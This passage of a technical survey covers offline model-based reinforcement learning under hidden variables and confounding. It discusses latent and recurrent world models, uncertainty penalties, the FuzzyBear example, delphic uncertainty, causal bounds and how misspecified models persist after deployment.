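$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\Big[\sum_t \log p(o_{t+1}\mid o_t,a_t,z)\Big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

where $p(z)$ is a standard normal distribution. The sum grows when $z$ helps to predict the transitions, and the divergence charges for the information stored in $z$.

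If each episode at the fixed gate counts as a task, storing the lock setting takes at least 0.69 nats. With one push per episode, storing it improves the prediction by the same 0.69 nats, so there is no net gain in training. A latent variable therefore doesn't help with the log of single pushes either. With two pushes per episode, the improvement is 1.39 nats.

During planning, each simulated particle draws one $z$ and one ensemble member and keeps both for the whole rollout. At the fixed gate, the gate would be unlocked for half of the particles and locked for the other half, so the predicted chance of success would be 50% for any number of pushes. The spread of the predictions across values of $z$ also directly measures ignorance about the hidden variable. For the good and bad gates, the standard deviation of the predicted chance of success is 0.30 before the first push, 0.24 after one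 failure and 0.14 after two. Disagreement between members for a given $z$ can then be used to detect a shortage of data, which it does well.

Perez and colleagues tested the method on a four-legged robot with a faulty leg, training on 12 of the 28 combinations of faulty leg and walking direction. With the latent variable, one ensemble learned faster across all the tasks than separate models did on each. It also did well on new combinations, starting from the first episode, with the networks fixed and only $q(z)$ updated. Updating $q(z)$ took 100 optimisation steps after every ten steps of walking, which may be too slow for some machines. The agent collected its own training data, so the results don't show how well the method works with a fixed log.

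The fourth design allows the hidden variable to change. The best-known example is the recurrent state-space model, which the Dreamer family of algorithms uses to learn from camera images. At each step, a transition network predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action, and an encoder corrects the prediction when the next image arrives. A rollout has no new images, so the transition network's predictions go uncorrected.

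Such a model can change a variable that should stay constant. If the transition network gave a locked gate a 5% chance of becoming unlocked between pushes, the predicted chance of opening the gate in five pushes would rise from 50% to 59%.

*Constrained Latent Action Policies for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Alles, Becker-Ehmck and colleagues, 2024) applies this design to fixed logs without an uncertainty penalty. The model also learns which actions are common in each latent state, and the policy may choose only those. Memory could make this restriction more useful. If the people in the log usually walked away after a failed push, a latent state that records the failure would make a second push unlikely, while a Markov model would still treat it as common. The method matched or beat two penalised ensemble methods on most benchmark logs with low-dimensional observations. Alles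 and colleagues say that model errors still accumulate over a rollout and suggest using short rollouts or more powerful models.

### A recurrent ensemble on real robots

Disagreement penalties have worked with a recurrent model on physical robots. *Robotic World Model* (2025) introduced a recurrent dynamics model, trained on its own multi-step predictions, for partially observed robots. In *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025), Li, Krause and Hutter added an ensemble to this model and called the result RWM-U. They trained walking policies entirely from logs and ran them on ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, and Unitree G1, a humanoid.

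RWM-U uses a recurrent network to process 32 steps of history, or 0.64 seconds. Five separate output networks each predict a mean and a variance for the next observation. The penalty is the variance of the five means, so it leaves out the variances they predict. The policy trains on rollouts of 100 steps, or two seconds.

The model's inputs include the robot's velocity and its joint positions, speeds and torques, but not whether a foot is touching the ground. Contact strongly affects what happens next, so the model also has to predict it during training, which makes its memory more likely to keep track of it. This is useful when a variable is available during training but not on the deployed robot, though it can't help with a variable that nobody recorded.

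In a test on ANYmal D, disagreement rose along with the prediction error over a rollout, while the learned variance stayed low. With a penalty weight of $\lambda = 0.2$, policies earned high rewards in the model, but the real robots walked unsteadily and often had collisions. With $\lambda = 2$, the robots stood still or barely moved, and with $\lambda = 1$ they walked stably.

Li and colleagues also varied the mix of simulated and real data for ANYmal D, keeping the total at one million transitions. The table shows normalised scores on the real robot.

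| Training data or policy | Score |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 simulated transitions | 0.82 |
| 800,000 simulated, 200,000 real | 0.91 |
| 600,000 simulated, 400,000 real | 0.78 |
| 400,000 simulated, 600,000 real | 0.59 |
| Policy that collected the data | 0.79 |
| Policy trained without a learned model in a carefully tuned simulator | 0.88 |

The 200,000 real transitions took about an hour to collect. Li and colleagues think that larger shares of real data did worse because the real robot rarely fell or came close to falling, so the model saw few examples of what to avoid.

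These experiments show that an uncertainty penalty and a model with memory can work together outside a simulator. They give less evidence of how much the memory contributed, because none of the comparisons changed the length of the history or removed it. The ensemble also has a weakness in handling hidden variables, because all five output networks receive the same recurrent summary. If that summary leaves out something important, all five networks lack it, and they may agree for the same reason that Markov models agree at the gate. Five separate recurrent networks might summarise the past differently, but they would need several times the computation.

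### Memory in the policy but not in the model

In NEUBAY, the long-rollout method of Ni and colleagues, the policy has memory but the dynamics models do not. Each rollout uses the same ensemble member throughout, so the policy can learn to identify that member from early results and act accordingly. The hope is that the policy will adapt to the real environment in the same way.

The slot machine example shows how this can help. The members disagree about the untried arm, so a policy trained across all of them learns to try it briefly and keep it only if it pays. This policy lost only a little when the untried arm was worse, and when it was better, the policy earned much more than one with a heavy uncertainty penalty, which never left the familiar arm.

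On the larger benchmarks, Ni and colleagues compared their recurrent policy with one that received only the current state. They tuned the share of real data for both.

| Benchmark | Policy with memory | Policy without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Walking and running, D4RL logs | 80.1 | 75.8 |
| Walking and running, NeoRL logs | 64.7 | 66.8 |
| Robot hand | 42.2 | 36.4 |
| Maze navigation | 43.2 | 1.3 |

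Memory made the difference between failure and partial success in the mazes, but it slightly lowered the average on the NeoRL logs. The policy can use its memory only to tell apart members that behave differently. At the fixed gate, they hardly do. If the members' success rates average 0.5 with a variance of 0.000025, a failed push lowers the expected success rate of the next push to

$$\frac{0.5-0.25-0.000025}{0.5} = 0.49995 .$$

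The real chance has fallen to zero. Even a perfect memory would learn almost nothing about the lock from these rollouts.

NEUBAY also mixes logged episodes into the policy's training data and starts its rollouts from logged histories. If the log contains repeated pushes, the training data will include real second pushes that fail and simulated ones that succeed half of the time. With equal weight on both, the policy would probably act as if a second push succeeded about a quarter of the time. That is closer than 0.5 to the true rate of zero, but the share of real data would unintentionally determine how strongly the policy accounts for the lock. Giving the dynamics models a memory as well would remove the contradiction between the real and simulated data.

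### When latent rollouts drift back to familiar states

Memory in the model can create a different problem for the penalty. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues tested whether disagreement tracks the errors of recurrent state-space models. They trained agents from camera images on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole, and moving a cheetah, a hopper and a two-legged walker. Single images don't show velocities, so the latent state had to supply them. They trained on each task with five random seeds, and in each run a separate ensemble of five networks learned to predict the next latent state.

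From each run, they took the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest, and simulated ten 50-step rollouts from each state. An added network translated the latent states into body positions. They then replayed the same actions in the real simulator and measured how far apart the two sets of positions were.

The error grew during rollouts from both familiar and unfamiliar states. Disagreement stayed low throughout the rollouts from familiar states, and in those from unfamiliar states it began high but quickly fell to the same low level while the error remained. The model also systematically overestimated rewards in a larger test with 1,000 random starting states per run. Its reward predictions were accurate when new images corrected the latent state at each step.

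Berger and colleagues explain this by an attractor effect, in which rollouts drift towards parts of the latent space that are common in the training data. There, the five networks receive familiar inputs and make similar predictions, even if the real body is doing something else. The agents had trained for a long time, so the familiar states probably include many from successful behaviour, which would explain the excessive rewards. The drift is less well supported than the falling disagreement, because the evidence for it comes from two-dimensional maps of selected rollouts. The researchers describe it as an observation, not a definitive finding. The agents also kept collecting data during training, so the results might differ with a fixed log.

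The same drift could undo the benefit of memory at the gate. If the log contains very few second pushes, the latent state after a failure would be unfamiliar, and the members might disagree about it for one step. If the next latent state then drifts back to the one for an unpushed gate, the members will agree on 0.5 again, and the rollout will no longer reflect the failure. Stopping a rollout as soon as disagreement is high would catch this case, but it would not help with the rollouts from familiar states, where the error grew without disagreement rising.

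RWM-U gave a more favourable result, perhaps because it feeds predicted observations back into the model instead of latent states. An ordinary ensemble on observed states also behaved differently in the *Biased Dreams* experiments, where its rollouts from an unfamiliar start became unstable and its disagreement stayed high. These comparisons involve different models and tasks, so they don't establish that predicting observations is safer. But they are a reason to try a recurrent model of the observations first when the log is low-dimensional, and to check any latent model by decoding its rollouts and comparing them with held-out episodes. A latent model can make large errors while its disagreement is low, but the decoded positions will still differ from the recorded ones.

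## Handling logs in which past decisions depended on the hidden variable

Memory lets a model use evidence about a hidden variable, but it doesn't correct for confounding, where the hidden variable influenced both the logged action and its outcome. For example, a doctor may have chosen gentler treatments for patients who looked frail. The effect of each treatment is then mixed with the effect of frailty in the log, and a model trained on it can mispredict the outcome of even a single decision. Correcting the error requires either a record of what influenced the decisions or assumptions that can't be confirmed from the log.

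### Hugging bears

*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) illustrates confounding with a small problem called FuzzyBear. An agent walks into a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability. Hugging a teddy earns 1, hugging a grizzly earns −0.5, and running away earns 0. In a second version, the agent can also stay at home and earn 0.6. Staying at home is the best choice, because even an agent that hugs every teddy and runs from every grizzly averages 0.5 in the forest.

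Suppose the logged agent could see the bears, and hugged 90% of the teddies and 10% of the grizzlies. The log contains the visit, the action and the reward, but not the kind of bear. Half of all visits end in a hug, and 90% of those hugs involve a teddy, so a model trained on this log predicts that a hug will earn

$$0.9\times 1 + 0.1\times(-0.5) = 0.85 .$$

An agent that hugged every bear without looking would earn only $0.5\times 1+0.5\times(-0.5)=0.25$. The planner sends the agent into the forest because 0.85 is higher than the 0.6 for staying at home. In the paper, the designers deliberately leave the bear out of the model because predicting whole images takes a lot of computation, but the effect is the same as if nobody had recorded the bear.

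Disagreement between ensemble members doesn't reveal the error, because with 10,000 logged visits, members trained on resampled logs predict about 0.85 and typically differ by 0.006. Predicting outcomes in pairs doesn't reveal it either if every visit involves a new bear.

The learned variance was large at the gates, but confounding can make it small, because an agent that could see the bears had few bad outcomes. The table shows what a model learns from the logs of agents with different levels of skill, measured as the share of bears the agent treated correctly. The last column gives the weight $\lambda$ that a penalty on the learned standard deviation would need to keep the planner at home.

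| Skill of the logged agent | Predicted reward for a hug | Real reward for hugging blindly | Learned standard deviation | $\lambda$ needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 99% | 0.985 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 2.6 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0 | No value is enough |

A log from a perfect expert therefore produces the largest error, even though the ensemble members agree and the learned variance is zero. Rezende and colleagues found the same trend when they generated 500 random policies and calculated what a model would learn from each. The model became too optimistic as the logged policy improved, and it was too pessimistic when the logged policy was bad. For example, if the logged agent mostly hugs grizzlies, the model learns that hugging is worse than it is.

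### Observing an action and setting it

Researchers in causal inference distinguish between observing that someone took an action and setting the action regardless of the circumstances. They write the second as $do(a)$. In the notation used for the averaged transition, where $o$ is the observed state and $h$ the hidden variable, the two expected rewards are

$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid o,a]=\sum_h p_b(h\mid o,a)\,\mathbb{E}[r\mid o,h,a],$$

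$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid o,do(a)]=\sum_h p_b(h\mid o)\,\mathbb{E}[r\mid o,h,a].$$

Seeing the logged agent hug a bear raises the probability that the bear is a teddy from 0.5 to 0.9. A planner's decision to hug doesn't change the bear, so the probability stays at 0.5. Ordinary training learns to predict the next state after a hug using the 0.9 probability, but a planner needs a prediction that uses 0.5. Both predictions average over the same outcomes for each kind of bear and differ only in these weights.

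Confounding can also make a good action look bad. Da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, describe doctors who prescribe aggressive treatment when they suspect a severe condition. Patients with severe conditions tend to do badly whatever the treatment, so aggressive treatment may correlate with poor outcomes in the log even if it helps. Rezende and colleagues mention a model that learns from hospital records that leaving the hospital makes people healthier.

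This error, called confounding, arises when the behaviour policy used information that the model lacks. A hidden variable that didn't influence the logged actions, such as the lock at the fixed gate, doesn't cause it. Rezende and colleagues point out that any information the policy used and the model lacks has this effect, so confounding can occur even when the log is complete. If a doctor read yesterday's notes but the model receives only today's measurements, yesterday's notes confound the model. Giving the model the history fixes this case, but not the case where the doctor noticed something and never wrote it down.

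When past decisions depended on the hidden variable, a model with memory can introduce a new error because it uses past actions to infer that variable. Suppose doctors gave a strong drug mainly to patients who looked robust. When a planner tries the strong drug in a rollout, the model will infer that the simulated patient is probably robust and predict a good recovery at every later step. That inference was reasonable when doctors chose the drug, but the planner chose it without seeing the patient, so its choice is not evidence of robustness.

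### Recording what led to each action

The error is easy to correct if the log contains a variable $z$ that carries all of the hidden variable's influence on the action. Among cases with the same $z$, the choice of action is then unrelated to the hidden variable, so comparing actions within such a group is fair. The backdoor correction averages the results over the groups, weighting each group by how often it occurs overall:

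$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid do(a)]=\sum_z p(z)\,\mathbb{E}[r\mid z,a].$$

Suppose the logged agent always intended to hug teddies and run from grizzlies, but did the opposite 10% of the time to explore. If the log records the intention, we can see that hugs earned 1 when the agent intended to hug and −0.5 when it intended to run. Each intention occurs half the time, so the corrected value of a hug is the average of the two, 0.25.

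This calculation requires every action to occur with every value of $z$. Without the random exploration, the log would contain no cases where the agent hugged a bear it had intended to run from, so the correction would have nothing to average.

Finding a suitable $z$ is often difficult when people made the decisions, but Rezende and colleagues note that designers of an artificial agent can choose and record one. Any quantity in the agent's program will work if the agent's internal state affects the action only through that quantity. They suggest the whole internal state, the probabilities that the policy gave to each action, or the intended action before exploration. The whole state contains the most information but is hard for a model to predict. Storing the action probabilities is probably the most practical choice for an existing controller with few actions, since it adds only a few numbers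 to each step. A hospital log usually has no equivalent, because a doctor's written reasons may omit part of what influenced the decision.

In its rollouts, the corrected model also draws a value of $z$ from a learned distribution at each step. The policy chooses an action based on that value, and the model adds both to its memory before predicting what happens next. Half of the time, the model would draw an intention to hug in the forest. A policy that follows the drawn intention earns 0.5, which a real agent that can see the bears could also earn. The planner therefore values the forest at 0.5 and stays at home. If the logged agent had preferred grizzlies, the policy could do the opposite of what that agent intended.

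The model can only evaluate policies that depend on nothing beyond the starting state, past actions and the values of $z$. For example, if $z$ is only the intention, the model cannot predict the return of a policy that reacts to the size of the bear. Evaluating that policy requires collecting data with it and retraining the model.

Rezende and colleagues tested the correction by training policies only inside models of the version with the home option. The logged agent had visited the forest half of the time and acted correctly there 90% of the time. The uncorrected model predicted rewards above 0.6 for the policies trained in it, but they earned less. Policies trained in the corrected model earned 0.6, as it predicted. In a three-dimensional maze where food appears at random on the left or the right, the corrected model's rollouts ended with food about half of the time, as they should, while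 the uncorrected model's did so too often.

The uncorrected model caused planning errors only when the planner searched three or more levels deep. The predicted value of entering the forest is an average over the logged agent's next actions. For a 90% skilled agent, that value is 0.425, which is correct for that agent and too low for the planner to choose the forest. The error appears only when the planner also fixes the next action as a hug. Checking only short plans may therefore miss confounding that affects longer ones.

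### Two worlds with the same log

If nobody recorded a suitable $z$, the log may not determine the answer. FuzzyBear provides a simple example. Half of the visitors hugged a bear, 90% of the hugs earned 1 and 10% earned −0.5, and everyone who ran earned 0. Two different forests would produce exactly these data:

- In forest A, half of the bears are teddies, and the logged agent could see which was which. Hugging blindly is worth 0.25, so the agent should stay at home.
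- In forest B, 90% of the bears are teddies, and the logged agent tossed a coin to decide whether to hug. Hugging blindly is worth 0.85, so the agent should go to the forest.

The model's prediction is correct in forest B. No amount of data of the same kind can show which forest produced the log, just as single pushes cannot distinguish the two gates.

*Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (Pace, Yèche and colleagues, 2023) measures how much a hidden confounder could matter when more than one account of it fits the logs. A compatible world is a complete account of the hidden variable, including its distribution, its effect on states and rewards, and its influence on the logged actions, that reproduces the distribution of the logged trajectories. Delphic uncertainty is the variance of a policy's value across compatible worlds.

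Let $Q$ be the value of an action, $w$ a compatible world and $\theta$ the parameters of a network trained within that world. The total variance of $Q$ splits into

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}(Q\mid\theta,w)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\big[\mathrm{Var}_\theta(\mathbb{E}[Q\mid\theta,w])\big]}_{\text{epistemic}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_w\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta\mathbb{E}[Q\mid\theta,w]\big)}_{\text{delphic}} .$$

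The first term is the randomness that remains within a world. The second is the disagreement between networks that assume the same world, and the third is the difference between worlds. With equal weight on the two forests and plenty of data, these terms are about 0.38, 0 and 0.09 for a blind hug. The members of an ordinary ensemble would barely disagree, because they all implicitly assume forest B.

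The delphic term depends on the weight given to each world. If forest B had nine times the weight of forest A, the term would fall from 0.09 to 0.03. The modeller can't tell from the log which weighting is right, so the term partly reflects the modeller's judgement, much as Young's third category of uncertainty depended on which hidden variable the modeller had in mind.

### Penalising the difference between worlds

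There are too many compatible worlds to list, so Pace and colleagues train a small number of them. In each world model, an encoder takes a logged trajectory and outputs a distribution for the hidden variable. Two other networks use the state and the hidden variable, one to predict the logged actions and the other to predict their value. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalizes the information stored in the hidden variable, as in the hidden-parameter models. The worlds differ in the number of dimensions of the hidden variable, from 1 to 16, and in the width of its prior distribution.

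The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Each world estimates the value of the current policy. It takes the value it learned for the logged behaviour and multiplies it by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities of choosing the action, averaging over the hidden variable.
2. The variance of these estimates across worlds is the delphic uncertainty $u_d(s,a)$.
3. The learner subtracts $\lambda u_d(s,a)$ from the target that it uses to update the value of the action.
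4. The policy improves, and the learner recalculates the uncertainty from time to time.

They add this penalty to conservative Q-learning (CQL), which learns values from the log without a dynamics model and lowers the values of actions that are rare in the log. Because the penalty applies to values, it can't simply replace the measure $u$ in a dynamics ensemble.

The first test simulated intensive-care patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The agent observed four measurements, including heart rate and blood pressure, and could choose any combination of antibiotics, ventilation and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The logged policy had access to each patient's diabetes status, but the log didn't include it. Pace and colleagues measured the strength of the confounding by $\Gamma$, the largest ratio between the probabilities of taking the same action under two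 values of the hidden variable. For the bears, $\Gamma$ is $0.9/0.1=9$.

Of the three kinds of uncertainty, epistemic fell most with more data, aleatoric rose most with noisier rewards, and delphic rose most with stronger confounding, as intended. Delphic uncertainty was also highest for vasopressors, the only treatment whose effect depended on diabetes in the simulation. This is good evidence that the measure can locate a confounder, since the world models were not given any information about which treatment was affected.

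The table shows average scores in the simulation, on a scale from 0 to 100, for a log with $\Gamma=46$.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Trial and error in the simulator | 67.8 |
| CQL with the delphic penalty | 54.9 |
| CQL with less weight on transitions with high delphic uncertainty | 44.7 |
| Imitating the logged actions | 38.5 |
| CQL | 31.1 |
| CQL restricted to actions with low delphic uncertainty | 24.6 |

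Excluding uncertain actions altogether did worse than ignoring the problem, so how a learner uses the uncertainty matters a good deal. Pace and colleagues also tried subtracting the uncertainty measure from the reward in a model-based method, as in *MOPO*. They left the results out of the comparison because neither ordinary model-based learning nor the delphic version ever beat a random policy. Since the underlying method failed too, this doesn't show that the penalty is unsuitable for dynamics models, but the idea still has no experimental support.

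The second test used records of more than 33,000 intensive-care stays at a hospital in Bern. The task was to decide when to give fluids and vasopressors to avoid circulatory failure. Pace and colleagues removed up to 14 variables, such as age, weight and diagnoses, and trained policies on the rest. They used the removed variables to estimate how well each policy would have done. Most of the 95% confidence intervals extend about one point either way.

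| Variables removed | $\Gamma$ | Imitation | CQL | CQL with the delphic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 | about 200 | 59.6 | 59.3 | 62.2 |
| Age | 48.2 | 64.7 | 64.4 | 66.5 |
| Neurological diagnosis | 29.1 | 61.8 | 59.6 | 65.7 |
| Respiratory diagnosis | 4.4 | 64.0 | 65.9 | 64.7 |
| None | 1 | 65.4 | 68.2 | 67.6 |

Removing all 14 variables lowered CQL's score by 8.9 points, and the penalty recovered about a third of that. With nothing removed, the penalty made little difference. These scores are estimates from logged data, not patient outcomes. The hospital's doctors knew things that were never recorded, so even the bottom row is probably somewhat confounded, and the estimates may be too.

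Six clinicians then compared treatments for 45 synthetic patients on whom the methods disagreed, without knowing which method had proposed each one. They generally preferred the delphic policy to imitation when much of the patient's background was missing, but preferred imitation when more information was available. In patients with severe but not extreme illness, the delphic policy seemed to give less fluid and fewer vasopressors than the doctors had. One clinician said that they too would be more conservative if they lacked information about a patient.

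The main weakness is that the trained worlds may be too similar. Pace and colleagues found that the sepsis estimate levelled off with about ten worlds, but this shows only that adding more worlds of the same kind makes little difference. The bear example shows how the method could miss a confounder completely. Storing the kind of bear does not improve training overall when the log contains only single visits, just as storing the lock setting does not help with single pushes. Every world might then settle on forest B, which would leave the delphic uncertainty close to zero. The method is more promising for logs with several decisions per episode.

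The user also has to choose $\lambda$. Pace and colleagues tried four values and kept the policy with the best estimated return on held-out data. A user without data on the hidden variable would have to make this choice using estimates that may themselves be confounded.

### Proxies and bounds

Other methods replace the sample of worlds with explicit assumptions. They differ most in how they expect the hidden variable to change over time.

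| Method | Behaviour of the hidden variable | Other requirements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy variables | Carries over between steps | Observations that reveal enough about it | A corrected average reward |
| Causal bounds | Fixed during an episode, but averaged again at each step when bounding values | Finite sets of states, actions and rewards, and plenty of data | A range for each reward, transition and value |
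| Optimistic reward shaping | Redrawn at each step | A known maximum reward, every action logged in every state, and further training in the environment | Guidance for exploration |

Venkatesh and Malikopoulos use the previous and current observations as proxies, which are recorded quantities that depend on the hidden variable. Groups of patients with different earlier readings contain different mixtures of low-risk and high-risk people, so comparing the groups' rewards can show how the reward depends on risk, much like solving simultaneous equations. This requires at least as many distinct mixtures as there are full states, meaning combinations of the observed state and the hidden variable. If the environment redraws the hidden variable at every step, earlier readings contain no information about its present value and the method fails.

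The theorem assumes that the matrix linking full states to readings has an inverse. The simulated hospital does not meet this assumption because its four observed states and two risk profiles make eight full states but only four possible readings, and an eight-by-four matrix cannot have an inverse. A real application would need richer measurements. In the simulation, the corrected model led to a return about 1.4% higher than the uncorrected one. The correction applies only to the reward, and the transition model is still the averaged one, so rollouts redraw the patient's risk every hour.

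Causal bounds require less information but give a less definite answer. For each action, the log shows the outcomes in the cases where someone chose it. In the remaining cases, the outcome could have been anything possible. If $p_b(a)$ is the share of cases with action $a$ and rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, the real reward for setting the action lies between

$$p_b(a)\,\mathbb{E}[r\mid a]+\big(1-p_b(a)\big)\,r_{\min}\quad\text{and}\quad p_b(a)\,\mathbb{E}[r\mid a]+\big(1-p_b(a)\big)\,r_{\max}.$$

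For a hug, the limits are 0.175 and 0.925. This range includes the values in both forests and the 0.6 for staying at home, so it correctly shows that the log doesn't contain enough information to decide between the two actions. A cautious planner would use the lower limit and stay at home.

Zhang and Zavlanos (2020), in *Transfer Reinforcement Learning under Unobserved Contextual Information*, obtain such ranges by searching over all joint distributions that fit the log. They test this on a robot moving through a grid towards a red or green goal. A hidden context affects the rewards in one version of the problem and the robot's movements in another. The robot that produced the log had access to this context.

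| Quantity | Real value | Estimate from the log | Causal bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for entering the red goal | 1.2 | 3.6 | 0.01 to 8.59 |
| Reward for entering the green goal | 3.2 | 1.9 | −0.36 to 4.32 |
| Chance that moving up succeeds on the left | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.10 to 0.88 |
| Chance that moving up succeeds on the right | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.12 to 0.90 |

The ordinary estimates rank the two goals in the wrong order. The bounds contain all the real values but are very wide. For a probability, the width equals the share of cases in which the logged robot did something else, which was 78% in both of the lower rows. More data of the same kind doesn't narrow the bounds.

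Zhang and Zavlanos use the bounds to speed up later learning in the environment. Their learner keeps each value estimate within its bounds, which prevents large errors early on, and it needed far fewer samples than ordinary Q-learning. The bounds on values are less reliable than those on single steps, because they combine averages that treat the context as if it were redrawn at each step, though it stays fixed. At the fixed gate, if everyone in the log pushed, the bounds on a single push would shrink to 0.5, and a planner would overrate repeated pushes as it does with a Markov model.

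Knowledge about the people in the log can narrow the range. Pace and colleagues describe sensitivity analysis, in which an expert sets an upper limit on $\Gamma$. Suppose a ranger is sure that the kind of bear changed the logged agent's chance of hugging by a factor of at most 3. Then the lowest value of a blind hug that fits the log is 0.625, so the forest is the better choice. If the factor could have been 3.3 or more, the lowest value is below 0.6 and the cautious choice is to stay at home. A modeller who can't name a limit can still report the threshold of 3.3 and ask someone who knows the log whether an influence that strong is plausible.

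Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, extend the upper limit to long sequences of decisions. If $b$ is the largest possible reward, their bound on the value of an observed state satisfies

$$\bar V(o)=\max_a\Big[p_b(a\mid o)\big(\hat r(o,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\bar V(o')]\big)+\big(1-p_b(a\mid o)\big)\big(b+\gamma\max_{o'}\bar V(o')\big)\Big].$$

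The first part uses the logged results of the action. The second assumes the best possible reward and next state whenever the logged agent did something else. For a single hug, this again gives 0.925.

The bound can guide an agent that learns by trial and error. After each step, the agent receives a bonus of $\gamma\bar V(o')-\bar V(o)$, where $\bar V$ is the bound, which encourages it to move towards promising states. The bonuses nearly cancel over a whole trajectory, so even an inaccurate bound doesn't change which policy is best, though it can slow learning.

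Juliani and colleagues created 18 test tasks by removing observations from simulated robots. Relative to the same learner without bonuses, the learner with causal bonuses had an average score of 1.29 and a median of 1.09. Bonuses based on ordinary CQL values gave an average of 0.85. The causal bonuses helped most when the removed variables strongly affected the reward. A hopping robot that couldn't sense its thigh angle scored 2,762 with the causal bonuses and 1,450 without them. When it couldn't sense any of its joint positions, it scored about 300 either way.

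A recurrent agent without bonuses had a higher average of 1.93 but a lower median of 0.89. It did extremely well on a few tasks and badly on most of the complex ones. The theory does not cover these tasks, because the proof assumes that the hidden variable is new at each step, and a joint angle carries over from one step to the next. The neural-network version also replaces several terms of the equation with approximations, so its output may not be a true upper bound.

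An optimistic bound is the wrong one for someone who has only a log. Replacing the best possible outcomes with the worst would give a pessimistic bound, but it would often be too low to be useful. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the logged agent took a certain action 90% of the time and always earned 1 for it. With $\gamma=0.99$, repeating that action forever appears to be worth 100. The pessimistic bound is only about 8, because it assumes a 10% chance at every step that the agent will earn nothing from then on.

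## Choosing new data that would expose the error

Questions that can't be settled from a log require new data. At the fixed gate, a few well-chosen observations would reveal the error much sooner than running the policy, recording what happens and refitting the model. Refitting may eventually change what the agent does, but a refitted Markov model is still wrong, and the agent can lose a lot of reward in the meantime.

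### What deployment teaches a Markov model

Suppose the agent has to choose at the start between the safe route, worth 0.6, and pushing the gate up to five times, which the model values at 0.87. It chooses the gate, and each deployed episode then adds an average of three pushes and half a success to the data. That is a success rate of 1/6, the same as in a log of such episodes.

A Markov model fitted to these episodes alone values the gate at 0.42, so the planner switches to the safe route. The chance that it has switched by 100 deployments is about 99%. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* updates its model in roughly this way, training it at regular intervals on a buffer of only newly collected transitions.

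Many people would instead keep the old data, since more data usually helps. If $n$ deployed episodes join the 10,000 single pushes in the original log, the success rate becomes

$$p_n = \frac{5{,}000 + 0.5\,n}{10{,}000 + 3\,n},$$

and the model values the gate at

$$\frac{1-(1-p_n)^5}{p_n}\,(p_n-0.05).$$

| Deployed episodes | Pushes in the pooled data | Success rate | Predicted value of the gate |
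|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.500 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 13,000 | 0.423 | 0.83 |
| 5,000 | 25,000 | 0.300 | 0.69 |
| 11,000 | 43,000 | 0.244 | 0.599 |

The predicted value drops below 0.6 when the success rate reaches about 0.245, after about 10,900 deployments. Each deployment earned 0.35 on average when the safe route would have earned 0.6, so the total loss is about 2,700. A larger original log would increase the loss, because the number of deployments needed grows in proportion to the log's size.

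Once the planner switches to the safe route, the agent stops pushing the gate and collects no more data about it. The model still predicts a success rate of about 0.245 for every push, although the real rate is 0.5 for a first push and 0 after a failure. The safe route is the right choice for now, but the planner chose it using the wrong rates. If the safe route's value later fell to 0.4, the best choice would be a single push, worth 0.45, but the planner would again choose five, worth 0.35.

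The data also stop at a bad moment because an agent keeps trying whatever it overrates, and so discovers its mistake, but avoids whatever it underrates. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, calls this the hot stove effect and shows that merely sampling less is enough to cause it. In one of his examples, a learner takes two samples of a quantity whose true average is zero, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. With a standard deviation of 1, the expected final average is −0.14, and about 59% of learners end up with an average below zero. The delivery job that needed the same gate five times is an extreme case, because the agent never tries it.

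### When new data support the wrong model

Now suppose the safe route stays available after a failed push. Another push reduces the reward by 0.05 but gives a chance of earning 1 instead of 0.6, so it seems worthwhile whenever the model predicts a success rate above 1/8. Data from deployment lowers the predicted rate towards 1/6 but no further. The agent therefore pushes up to five times in every episode, no matter how long it runs or how often someone refits the model. It earns 0.65 on average, whereas taking the safe route after one failure would earn 0.75.

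This would be hard to notice by comparing predicted and actual returns. With a success rate of 1/6, the model predicts an average return of 0.66.

The economists Esponda and Pouzo (2015) study this kind of trap in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, where an agent's possible models are all wrong. They prove that if the agent's pattern of states and actions settles down, its beliefs concentrate on the models that best fit the data from its own behaviour. In one example, a sale today makes a sale tomorrow more likely, but a monopolist thinks sales on different days are independent, much as the Markov model treats pushes. Always charging a high price would make a low price look better, and vice versa, so the monopolist can end up alternating between them. In another example, an agent believes investment produces nothing, so it doesn't invest and never sees any evidence to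 the contrary.

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply the same theory to AI agents and find that bad behaviour can either persist or come and go in cycles. Both can happen at the gate. The five-push policy persists when the safe route stays available, but if the agent has to choose at the start, occasional exploratory pushes can produce a cycle. Half of these single pushes succeed, which raises the pooled success rate above 0.245, so the planner returns to the gate. It then fails repeatedly, which lowers the rate until the planner leaves again.

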